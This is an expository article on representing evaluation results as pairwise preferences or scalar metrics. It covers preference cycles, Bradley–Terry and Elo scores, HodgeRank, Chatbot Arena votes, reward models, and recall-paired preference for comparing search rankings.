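# Pairwise preferences and scalar metrics as ways of representing performance

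## Two ways to record how well a system performs

Suppose two software agents fix the same bug in a program, one in 10 steps and the other in 90. The usual measure for such agents is success rate, the share of tasks a system completes, and both runs score 1 on it. An evaluator who compares the two runs directly, and who prefers the quicker agent when both reach the same point, would record a win for the first.

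Evaluators of search engines, game-playing programs and language models record performance both as a number for each system or output and as a preference between two of them. Some researchers hold that preferences are more expressive. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, writes of "increasing evidence" that they can be. Whether this is true depends largely on what "expressive" means, and people use the word for three different claims.

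### Metrics and preference functions

A scalar metric, such as accuracy or success rate, is a function that gives each output or system one number. We write μ(f) for the number that metric μ gives to output f.

Preference-based evaluation compares two outputs directly, without first scoring each one. It uses a preference function, Δ(f, g), which is positive if f is preferred, negative if g is preferred, and zero if neither is. Swapping the two outputs reverses the sign, so Δ(g, f) = −Δ(f, g). In *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics*, Diaz and Ferraro (2022) define such a function for search results, with values between −1 and 1 whose size shows how strong the preference is. *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) defines a coarser function, which takes an input and the texts that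 two systems wrote for it and returns a win, a draw or a loss.

Every metric yields a preference function by subtraction: Δ(f, g) = μ(f) − μ(g). For the two agents above, success rate gives 1 − 1 = 0. The reverse does not hold. Suppose that a task has three milestones, and that the rule prefers whichever of two agents was first to more of them. Three agents reach the milestones at these steps:

| Agent | Milestone 1 | Milestone 2 | Milestone 3 |
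|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

A beats B because it reaches milestones 1 and 3 before B does. B beats C on milestones 1 and 2, and C beats A on milestones 2 and 3. A metric μ that reproduced these results would need μ(A) > μ(B) > μ(C) > μ(A), which would make μ(A) greater than itself. No metric can therefore represent the rule, even though it is neither random nor careless.

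Preferences also lose information, because they don't record how well either system performed. One agent may beat another when both are useless. With a score, an evaluator can compare a system with a threshold or with last year's system. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Visitors who cannot pick a winner may press "tie" or "both are bad", and the second button records that both answers were poor, which a preference alone cannot show.

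### Outputs and systems, logs and judges

A single comparison covers two outputs for one task. Evaluators usually want to compare two systems over many tasks, so they need a rule for combining the comparisons. Diaz averages the values of Δ over the tasks. Deriu and colleagues count wins, draws and losses, and test whether one system wins significantly more often than the other.

The way results are combined across tasks can change which system appears better. Diaz constructs a case with five tasks, of which system A solves all five and system B solves four. On those four, B is one step quicker (1 step against 2 on one task, 10 against 11 on the other three). A solves the fifth in a single step and B fails it. A's success rate is 100%, with a mean of 7.2 steps per solved task, and B's is 80%, with a mean of 7.75. A leads on both averages, although B won four of the five comparisons. Diaz calls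 it an error to conclude that A dominates. That is fair for speed, but A solved a task that B could not, and a user who most needs to avoid failures would still choose A. If Δ is the difference of one metric over the same tasks, the problem cannot arise, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. It arises here because B's mean step count leaves out the task it failed, and because a count of wins ignores how large each win was.

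Comparisons also differ in their source. Some come from logs, where an evaluator applies a fixed rule to stored records of what the systems did. Others come from judges, who may be people or language models (called model judges). With logs, an evaluator can compare any number of systems on the same tasks and repeat the comparison without collecting new votes. But the rule must correctly define what counts as progress. Diaz acknowledges that measures of this kind are less valid when the intermediate goals poorly match what users want.

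Automated metrics can disagree widely with human raters about which of two systems is better, and converting a metric's scores into preferences does not make it more accurate. Deriu and colleagues took popular automated metrics for chatbots, summaries and translations, converted the scores into preferences output by output, and compared the resulting verdicts on pairs of systems with those of human raters. Only about half of the verdicts matched. In some 30% of cases on average, the metric showed a significant difference where the human ratings showed none, and in roughly 10% to 20% it reversed the human ranking.

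### Ties, cycles and discriminative power

Two outputs tie when a measure does not distinguish between them. The outputs may still differ, as the runs of 10 and 90 steps do. A task on which two systems tie does not help decide which is better. In the agent benchmarks that Diaz examined, about three quarters of the comparisons under success rate were ties.

Preferences are transitive if A over B and B over C always imply A over C. Preferences computed by subtracting metric scores are always transitive. A cycle is a pattern such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no score can reproduce. Rock–paper–scissors is a familiar example, and the three agents in the table form another. When outcomes vary from one occasion to the next, "A over B" means that A beats B more than half the time, so one lucky win by a weak player does not create a cycle.

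Discriminative power is the share of system pairs between which a measure finds a statistically significant difference. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so a measure that finds a significant difference in 95 of them has a discriminative power of 50%. Diaz and Ferraro take the method from the information-retrieval researcher Sakai and count a difference as significant at p < 0.05, using tests that correct for the number of pairs. Without this correction, 190 tests on equally good systems would produce nine or ten false positives on average.

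Discriminative power measures how often an evaluator can tell two systems apart. A confident verdict for the worse system counts as much as one for the better, so an evaluator can have high discriminative power and still be inaccurate. The spurious differences that Deriu and colleagues found would all have raised the discriminative power of the metrics involved.

### The Bradley–Terry model

People who collect comparisons often turn them back into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item one score and makes the probability of winning depend only on the difference between two scores. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of items A and B, then

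P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also gives an older form that is easier to work by hand. Each item has a positive strength, equal to e raised to its score, and its chance of beating another item is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A, B and C have strengths 6, 2 and 1, then A beats B with probability 6/8, or 75%, B beats C with probability 2/3, or 67%, and A beats C with probability 6/7, or 86%. The corresponding scores are about 1.79, 0.69 and 0. Adding the same amount to all three scores would not change these probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Elo ratings, used in chess, are based on the same formula in different units, with a 75% chance of winning corresponding to a lead of about 191 points.

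The first two probabilities in this example determine the third, so an analyst can estimate how A would fare against C even if the two have never met. This avoids many comparisons when there are many items. But if C wins 60% of its meetings with A, no set of strengths reproduces all three figures, and the fitted scores can only approximate them. The basic model also does not handle ties, though Fang and colleagues list extensions that do.

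Work on language models uses the formula at both levels described above. In training, the items are responses to a prompt, and developers fit a reward model, which is trained to give each response a single score. On a leaderboard, the items are whole language models. A cycle among three responses to one prompt does not imply a cycle among three language models, or vice versa.

### Three senses of "more expressive"

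Some patterns of preference cannot be represented by any set of scores, and the three agents in the table are enough to prove this mathematically. Fang and colleagues compare the number of free parameters. Among n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which can have its own win probability, whereas the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 free scores. For ten systems, that is 45 probabilities against 9 scores. The value of this extra flexibility depends on how often real judges, games or agents produce cycles, which cannot be determined by counting parameters.

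Another claim is that a direct comparison can keep distinctions that a given metric discards. The runs of 10 and 90 steps are one example. Diaz and Ferraro give another from search, using reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. Two result lists that both start with a relevant document each score 1, even if the remaining relevant documents come right after it in one list and hundreds of places lower in the other. A comparison that uses all the relevant documents distinguishes the two lists.

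A better metric would also distinguish the two agents. Success divided by the number of steps gives them 1/10 and 1/90, and Diaz uses this metric as one of his baselines. How much a pairwise comparison adds therefore depends on the metric it is tested against, and a fair test includes good metrics as well as crude ones. Diaz replies that dividing by steps commits the evaluator to an exact exchange rate, in which a run twice as long is worth half as much, and that the right rate may differ between domains. Preferring the quicker run requires no such rate. This argument concerns how much an evaluator must assume, so it would hold even if no cycles occurred.

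The remaining claim is that judges may reveal more when asked to compare than when asked to rate. Chiang and colleagues chose votes over scores for their website because it is hard to hold many different users to one grading standard. That is a sensible reason for the design, but it does not measure whether comparisons reveal more. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) describes a possible mechanism. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both of two handwriting specimens. The mood would raise a separate rating of either one, but it largely cancels out when the judge compares them. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse, so that the comparison exaggerates the gap.

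Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. If comparing logs produces fewer ties than comparing success rates, success rate discards some information, but the preferences may still all be transitive. A well-documented cycle in people's choices does not show that ratings from the same people would have contained less information. Judges might also be far steadier when comparing than when rating, even if all their comparisons fit a single scale. The claims do get combined in practice. Diaz's experiments concern what success rate discards, but for his general remark about expressiveness he cites two 2024 papers on learning from human feedback, one of which Fang and colleagues list among discussions of what Bradley–Terry reward models cannot represent.

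### From handwriting specimens to chatbots

Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. In his method, an observer compares each pair of specimens many times and may not answer "equal". The method converts the proportion of wins into a distance on a scale. In the simplest version, a specimen that wins 75% of the time lies about 0.95 units above its rival, where the unit is the spread in an observer's impressions of one specimen across occasions. In 1929, Zermelo introduced what is now called the Bradley–Terry model to rate players in tournaments, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. Like Thurstone's method, it turns comparisons into a scale.

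Researchers also applied the method to search engines, showing judges two lists of results side by side and asking which was better. Later they inferred the preference from clicks instead. In interleaving, which Diaz and Ferraro describe, an experimenter merges the rankings of two systems into one list, shows it to an ordinary user, and prefers the system that ranked more of the clicked results near the top. Diaz and Ferraro report that Chapelle and colleagues found such experiments sensitive across a variety of search settings. Diaz and Ferraro's own method needs no live users, because it uses stored relevance judgments to work out which list various kinds of user would prefer.

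Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for one or the other or records a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Its operators ranked the models by Elo ratings at first, then switched to Bradley–Terry scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) calls these scores more robust, though they assume an unbiased sample of comparisons. As with Thurstone's specimens, people supply preferences and the published result is one number for each model.

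## When comparisons can be reduced to a single score

The comparisons among the three agents in the milestone example form a cycle, so no metric can represent them. Without a cycle, whether a score is enough depends on what it has to reproduce. Some evaluators need only the order of the items. Others want the gap between two scores to give the probability that one item beats the other, which is a much stronger demand.

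### Reproducing an order

A score can reproduce any preference over a finite set of items that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two items, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. One such score is the number of items in the set that an item is at least as good as, including itself. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every item counted for B, so A's score is no lower than B's. If A is strictly better, A's count also includes A itself, which B's count does not, so A's score is higher. For example, if P is the best of four agents, Q and R tie, and S is the worst, their scores are 4, 3, 3 and 1.

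The condition on ties is easy to break. An evaluator who ignores differences of a single step will call 10 and 11 steps a tie, and likewise 11 and 12, but will prefer 10 steps to 12. These preferences contain no cycle, since only one of the three comparisons has a winner. But no single score can represent them, because it would have to give all three runs the same number and also put the 10-step run ahead of the 12-step run. Significance tests produce this pattern too when A differs significantly from C but B differs significantly from neither.

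Even a complete and transitive preference over an infinite set may be impossible to represent with a single score. The economist Gerard Debreu showed this in 1954 with lexicographic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* defines them for bundles of two goods: the bundle with more of good 1 is always better, and good 2 matters only when the amounts of good 1 are equal. An evaluator who ranks agents by success rate and uses speed only to break ties has preferences of this kind.

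To see why no score works, let the amount of each good be any real number from 0 to 1, and suppose that a score u did exist. For each amount x of good 1, u(x, 1) would be greater than u(x, 0), leaving a gap between them. Gaps for different amounts of good 1 could not overlap, because every bundle with more of good 1 would score higher than every bundle with less. Each gap would contain at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so there would be a different fraction for every real number from 0 to 1. This is impossible because a numbered list can include every fraction but not every real number in that range.

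This problem does not arise in practice, because evaluators compare finitely many outputs and round their measurements. Suppose an evaluator ranks agents by the number of tasks solved out of 100 and breaks ties in favor of fewer total steps. If every agent takes fewer than 10,000 steps, the score 10,000 × (tasks solved) − (steps) gives the same ranking. A benchmark can therefore use a scalar metric even when one criterion has absolute priority over another. On a finite set, a score can reproduce any preferences unless they contain a cycle, an inconsistent mixture of wins and ties, or a pair with no verdict.

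### Reproducing win probabilities

The scores 4, 3, 3 and 1 only rank the items. Squaring them would give the same ranking, so the sizes of the gaps between them have no meaning. In the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, the gap between two items' scores determines how often one beats the other.

The condition for such scores to exist is simplest in terms of log-odds. If A beats B with probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, ℓ(A, B), are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even match has log-odds of 0, and swapping the items reverses the sign. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the scores:

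ℓ(A, B) = u(A) − u(B)

If we add up the log-odds around a closed loop of comparisons, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero:

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0

Conversely, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, then Bradley–Terry scores exist and are unique apart from an added constant. The proof assumes that no probability is exactly 0 or 1 and that the comparisons connect all the items. It gives one item a score of 0 and scores every other item by summing the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from the first item to that one. Different chains must give the same sum, because going along one and back along the other makes a loop.

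Currency markets follow a similar rule, as Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. If nobody can profit by changing money from one currency into others and back again, then each currency has a consistent price. The logarithms of the exchange rates correspond to the log-odds.

Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 in each case, so under the Bradley–Terry model the odds of A beating C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a 69% chance. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.405 instead of 0, and no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce all three win rates. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 still represent the order perfectly, because A beats both of the others more often than not, and B does the same against C.

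The model rules out much more than cycles. Ten systems have 45 pairwise win probabilities but only 9 free scores, so the probabilities must satisfy 36 independent conditions. If every pair has been compared, checking the 36 triangles that contain one chosen system is enough.

An item that wins every comparison in the data causes a separate difficulty. Fang and colleagues note that its estimated score goes to infinity, because every increase in the score makes the record of wins more probable. The item belongs at the top of the ranking, but the data do not determine how far above the others it should be.

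*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) considers datasets in which each entry contains a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. If the winner and the loser for a given prompt come from two independent sources, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. For example, if one response makes up 30% of the winners and 10% of the losers, and another makes up 20% of each, their scores are ln 3 and 0. The first beats the second in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the entries and loses to it in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so it wins 75% of their comparisons, as the Bradley–Terry formula requires. Developers who write the better response by editing the worse one break this independence, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may then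 be wrong for the data.

### Separating the score part from the cyclic part

When the loops do not sum to zero, an analyst can measure how far the comparisons are from fitting a single score. HodgeRank, a method from Jiang and colleagues, starts from a table with one number for each pair, such as the log-odds. It uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the table, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. These differences are the score part of the table, and the remainder is the cyclic part, which no score can represent.

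If every pair has equal weight, each item's score is simply the average of its log-odds against all the items, counting 0 for the item against itself. For the three items that win 60% of the time, A scores (0.405 + 0.405)/3 = 0.270, B scores 0 and C scores −0.270. The table then splits as follows, with small discrepancies from rounding:

| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
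| A over B | 0.405 | 0.270 | 0.135 |
| B over C | 0.405 | 0.270 | 0.135 |
| C over A | −0.405 | −0.541 | 0.135 |

Summed over the table, the squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds, so we can express the cyclic part as a share of the total. Here it is about 11%. If C instead beat A 60% of the time, forming a cycle like rock–paper–scissors, all three scores would be 0 and the cyclic share would be 100%.

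Despite its name, the cyclic part can be greater than zero when the preferences contain no cycle, as in the table above, where it is 11%. Any value above zero means that the win rates do not add up as the scores require, and an actual cycle is only the extreme case.

Whether the comparisons add up also depends on the scale. Jiang and colleagues list log-odds as one of several possible inputs, along with the average difference between ratings and the share of wins minus the share of losses. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, wins minus losses is 0.2 for each step. The two steps add up to 0.4, so there is no cyclic part if A beats C 70% of the time. On the log-odds scale, the corresponding figure is about 69%.

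Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. When it is small, the scores account for most of the data, but when it is large, there may be no reasonable overall ranking. They stress that the inconsistency need not be error or noise. The inconsistency can also be confined to part of the ranking. In their example, gourmets disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The ranking is reliable between the groups but not within them.

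When some pairs have never been compared, consistency in every triangle does not guarantee that the comparisons can be reduced to a single score. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six items in which every triangle is consistent but the loop through all six is not. This matters for leaderboards with many systems, where a large share of the possible pairs may have few comparisons or none.

### A fitted score can reverse the order

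In the 60% example, the fitted scores get the probabilities slightly wrong and the order right. They can also get the order wrong, even when there is no cycle. Suppose that A beats B 51% of the time and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. A beats both of the others, so A should apparently come first. But if all three pairs play equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, with scores of about 1.47 for B, 0.78 for A and 0 for C. The fitted probabilities are far from the real ones:

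| Match | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51% | 33% |
| A against C | 51% | 69% |
| B against C | 99% | 81% |

When every pair plays the same number of matches, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their total wins, a result that *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates and proves. With 100 matches per pair, A wins 102 in total, B wins 148 and C wins 50. The fitted win rates give each item exactly these totals, but they distribute the wins among opponents differently than the actual results do.

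In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) find that Elo scores can put the wrong player first in three-player games where one player narrowly beats both rivals and the runner-up easily beats the third. This happens over a substantial range of win rates. They describe such games as transitive but not additive. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would represent the order correctly, so a single number is enough to rank these players, but a number chosen to fit the win rates can give a different order from the head-to-head results. They propose giving each player two numbers instead.

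Ranking B first can be reasonable. B wins 74% of its matches and A only 51%, so B is the better choice for someone who expects to face A's and B's rivals in equal proportions. Bertrand and colleagues count the result as a failure because the scores predict the wrong winner when A meets B. A comes first if C doesn't play, but if C does, A comes first only when A and B meet more than 24 times as often as either meets C. A change in the schedule can therefore change the leader even if no player gets better or worse.

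Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model's scores depend on which responses were in the training data, because the model scores one response at a time but learns those scores from comparisons with other responses. A preference model takes both responses as input, and they argue that it is much less sensitive to the choice of training responses. This objection to reward models applies only when the Bradley–Terry assumption is false. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the assumption is true, the best fit gives the correct probability for every pair in the data, however often each pair appears.

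A different curve can help in some cases. The Bradley–Terry model converts score differences into probabilities with a fixed S-shaped curve. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) instead estimates the curve from the data and requires only that it never goes down. The curve can therefore be flat and fit the 60% example by giving 60% for score gaps of both 1 and 2. No curve that meets this requirement fits the 51% example. If A's score is at least as high as B's, the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between B and C, so A should beat C at least 99% of the time. If B's score is higher, B should win at least half its matches against A. The data contradict both predictions.

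### What a fit recovers when the model is wrong

An analyst can fit the Bradley–Terry model to data that violate its assumptions. Several papers from 2026 examine what the resulting scores mean. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) warns that such violations distort the ranking and any statistical conclusions drawn from it, and proposes a model that estimates a score part and a cyclic part together.

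Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty for predicting outcomes with the wrong probabilities, and average it over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears. Pairs that meet more often therefore have more influence on the fit, which is why the schedule matters in the 51% example.

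One experiment fitted scores to artificial comparisons among 16 items with known preferences. One version of the data followed the Bradley–Terry model. The other used altered win probabilities that no scores could reproduce, though the closest scores were the same as in the first version. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both versions. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the data that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the altered data. More comparisons improved the estimate of the best available scores but could not remove the error caused by using scores.

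Xing describes how a similar failure could arise when people judge responses. In the model, response A is truly better than B, and B is truly better than C, but judges notice some differences more easily than others. B and C might be worded almost identically, so that a mistake in C stands out, while A is laid out so differently that it is hard to compare with either. Judges might then prefer A to B and A to C about 60% of the time each, and B to C about 88% of the time. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B would collect 128 wins and A 120, so the fit ranks B first even though every majority is correct. These win rates are much less extreme than 51% and 99%. The defence of B's lead in a game doesn't apply here, since A really is the best response and B gains only because the difference between B and C is the easiest to see.

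The full table of win rates would put A first in this case. But Xing also shows that such a table alone cannot identify the best response if judges may lean towards one for reasons unrelated to its quality. For any ranking of the responses, some combination of judges' attention and leanings would produce exactly the same votes. A preference model trained on those votes has the same problem as a reward model.

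Xing measured the size of this misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena. The original data contain 57,477 votes on 64 language models. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then keeping the largest connected group, left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total. Because chance alone produces some cyclic part, Xing also simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share in these simulations averaged 2.5% (p = 0.008 for the observed share).

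The Bradley–Terry model is therefore close to right for these votes, but not exact. Using the best scores in place of the observed win rates loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote, where the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. The loss is almost the same, about 0.0032 bits, in the example with three win rates of 60%, where the fitted rates are 57%, 57% and 63%. After a rough correction for chance, Xing puts the loss for the Arena votes nearer 0.0013 bits. The evidence also weakens to p = 0.06 if each tie counts as half a win for both sides. No single triangle of models stood out, so the result does not establish that any three of them form a cycle. Other evidence is needed to determine whether people's preferences are cyclic.

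### Ties and incomparable pairs

A score assumes that preferences are complete, since for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. But people's preferences may be incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best, and so has no need to rank the other four. Similarly, someone choosing a single system to use doesn't need to rank the others once they know which they prefer.

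Two items are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. A slight improvement to one item would break a tie, but it can leave incomparable items incomparable. Suppose an evaluator prefers one agent to another only if it is at least as good in both success rate and speed, and better in at least one. Agent D solves 90% of its tasks and takes 50 steps on average. Agent E solves 80% and takes 20 steps, so the evaluator prefers neither. Agent F also solves 80%, but in 19 steps. The evaluator prefers F to E, but still prefers neither D nor F to the other. If D and E were equally good, F would be better than D.

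No single score can represent this rule, because any score that ranks F above E must also rank D against both, and the evaluator deliberately left those comparisons open. For example, D comes first if the score is success rate, but last if it is success rate divided by steps. Recording both success rate and steps for each agent would preserve the rule exactly.

Recording preferences instead of scores does not necessarily distinguish outputs that are equally good from outputs that are incomparable. The preference function Δ is zero in both cases. An evaluator who wants to keep the distinction needs to record "incomparable" as a fourth result, in addition to a win, a loss and a tie.

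According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some incomplete preferences can be completed in only one way, and the most natural explanation is that the person lacks information, in which case more evidence would settle the comparison. Jiang and colleagues distinguish missing comparisons from ties by storing a weight with each value. A pair that nobody compared has a weight of zero and does not affect the scores, while an observed tie pulls the two scores together. The isotonic model, however, can return a tie just because there is too little data to rank two items.

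An even split of votes is also ambiguous. It may mean that the judges found two responses equally good, or that half strongly preferred one and half the other. Xing adds that one response may be much better in a way that few judges notice. Votes alone cannot distinguish these cases, but response times may help. In a study that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, but a single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Judging angles is also much simpler than judging written answers, so the finding may not apply to them.

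### What differences leave out

Converting scores into preferences loses information even when the preferences fit a score perfectly. Suppose three systems have success rates of 90%, 80% and 70% on one benchmark, and 30%, 20% and 10% on another. The differences between systems are the same on both benchmarks, so the preference functions are identical. No number of comparisons can recover the 60-percentage-point gap between the two sets of rates. If the evaluator records only which system won, the sizes of the differences are lost too, and rates of 90%, 30% and 10% would give the same results.

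Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only relative to the other items in the set. Analysts have to choose a zero point, and Fang and colleagues describe the common convention of making the scores sum to zero. A score of 0 then means average for that set. If a very weak system joins, the scores of all the existing systems rise, although none has improved.

For reward models, the constant can differ for every prompt, because each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore do not determine whether a response that scores 2 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 1 on another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes the related criticism that scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model show which response is preferred but not how good it is, which makes it hard to set a threshold for acceptable answers.

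The paper's solution is to add labels that classify responses as good, normal or bad, and to train the model to place its scores in the matching range. For each of the four model sizes tested, average accuracy on four reward-model benchmarks rose or fell by less than one percentage point. The labels supply an absolute level that the comparisons lack. Comparing every system with a reference of known quality would also fix the scale, but someone would first have to establish the reference's quality by other means.

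## Comparing ranked search results without a metric

Search engineers often don't need an absolute score, because they mainly want to know which of two systems ranks documents better for the same queries. The standard method still scores each system's list with a metric, using people's labels of which documents are relevant to each query. Diaz and Ferraro argue that scoring each list separately loses much of the information in the labels, so they compare the two lists directly.

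### What the usual metrics discard

Let x₁ be the position of the first relevant document in list X, x₂ the position of the second, and so on up to xₘ, where m is the number of relevant documents. If every document is either relevant or not, three common metrics are:

| Metric | Score of list X |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1/x₁ |
| Average precision | the average of i/xᵢ over all m relevant documents |
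| NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) | the sum of 1/log₂(xᵢ + 1), divided by the same sum for a perfect list |

Unlike reciprocal rank, average precision uses every relevant document, but different lists can still tie. If one list has its two relevant documents at positions 2 and 6, and another has them at 3 and 4, both score 5/12. Someone who wants only one relevant document would prefer the first list, and someone who wants both would prefer the second.

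More often the scores differ, but only slightly. Suppose a system moves the tenth relevant document from position 100 to position 50. A reader who wants ten relevant documents now has 50 fewer results to read, but the sum in NDCG rises by only 0.026. Moving the first relevant document from position 2 to position 1 saves a reader from reading just one result, but raises the sum by 0.369, about 14 times as much. In average precision, the factor i gives later documents more weight, but the second change still counts five times as much as the first.

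Diaz and Ferraro examined the systems that research groups submitted to a 2019 document-ranking task at TREC, a series of shared search evaluations. When they compared two ranked lists, the i-th relevant document was at different positions about 93% of the time, but most differences in the metric NDCG were close to zero.

This emphasis on the top of the list is reasonable if most people read only a few results, but it works poorly for a lawyer or a medical reviewer who has to find nearly everything. Evaluators often don't know how their users are divided between these extremes, yet they assume a particular division when they choose a metric.

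### Recall-paired preference

Diaz and Ferraro start from imaginary users who each want a particular number of relevant documents. A user who wants i of them reads down the list until the i-th one appears, and prefers the list where that happens sooner. The evaluator finds each user's preference and then averages them:

Δ(X, Y) = Σ p(i) × sgn(yᵢ − xᵢ)

The sum runs from i = 1 to m. The sign function, sgn, is 1 if X reaches its i-th relevant document sooner, −1 if Y does, and 0 if they tie. The weight p(i) is the share of users who want exactly i relevant documents. In the basic version, every group has the same weight, 1/m. A result of 1 means all users prefer X. If nobody is indifferent, a result of 1/3 means twice as many users prefer X as prefer Y.

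The information-retrieval researcher Stephen Robertson showed that average precision is the mean precision these same users experience if each number of wanted documents is equally likely. Average precision and recall-paired preference can therefore assume the same population of users, but average precision adds up how well each user is served, while recall-paired preference gives each user one vote.

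Counting votes also discards information, because it ignores how many results each group saves. Suppose that list V has its relevant documents at positions 2, 4 and 6, and list W has them at 1, 3 and 500. W wins by 1/3, because two of the three groups read one fewer result with W, although the third group reads 494 more. Lists can also still tie. For example, a list with relevant documents at positions 2 and 6 has the same average precision as a list with them at 3 and 4, and the two lists also get one vote each.

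Systems usually return only the top part of their ranking, so some relevant documents may be missing. Diaz and Ferraro treat these as ranked at the bottom of the collection. If X returns four of six relevant documents and Y returns three, X wins the fourth vote, and the fifth and sixth are ties. Only the order of the positions matters, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the size of the collection. A metric based on the average position of the relevant documents would depend heavily on that size.

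The evaluator can also extend the method to labels with several grades of relevance, by adding users who accept only documents above a certain grade, and to queries with several subtopics, by adding users who care about only one subtopic.

### Three rankings that form a cycle

Recall-paired preference can produce cycles, as in the following constructed example. Three lists each contain three relevant documents, at these positions:

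| Documents wanted | X | Y | Z | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | X, Y, Z |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 8 | Y, Z, X |

X beats Y among users who want one or two documents, Y beats Z among those who want one or three, and Z beats X among those who want two or three. Each result is 2 to 1, so Δ is 1/3 for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, a cycle that no score can reproduce.

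Average precision gives the lists about 0.58, 0.42 and 0.40, so X comes first and Z last. NDCG gives the same order. The average position of the relevant documents is 5 in all three lists, so the three would tie on a metric based on it.

Each user wants to read as few results as possible. A single number can represent that preference, so no individual user's preferences are cyclic. The cycle appears when the evaluator takes a majority vote among users with different needs, as in the classic voting paradox.

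Whether there is a cycle also depends on the weights. Diaz and Ferraro also test weights proportional to 1/i, which here give the three groups 55%, 27% and 18% of the vote. Users who want one document then decide every comparison, and the order is X, Y, Z with no cycle. With weights that fall more slowly, modelled on the discount in NDCG, the largest group has 47% and the cycle remains. In this example, the cycle disappears only when one group has at least half of the vote.

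Diaz and Ferraro do not report how often cycles occur in their data. Their case for the method is that it distinguishes more systems than existing metrics do.

### Results on search and recommendation data

The experiments covered 16 datasets. Thirteen came from TREC tasks in news and web search, with 43 to 249 queries and 30 to 110 systems each. The other three covered recommendations of films, books and beers, with 6,005 to 17,564 users and 21 systems each.

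Recall-paired preference usually agreed with average precision and NDCG. On Robust, a news-search dataset from 2004, it preferred the same list as each metric in about 90% of the sampled comparisons. The disagreements mostly involved lists with similar scores. Recall-paired preference and the other metrics all agreed with reciprocal rank only about half the time, partly because reciprocal rank produces many ties.

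The rankings of whole systems were also similar. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Averaged over the datasets, τ was 0.86 between recall-paired preference and average precision, and 0.87 between recall-paired preference and NDCG. Between the two metrics, τ was 0.89.

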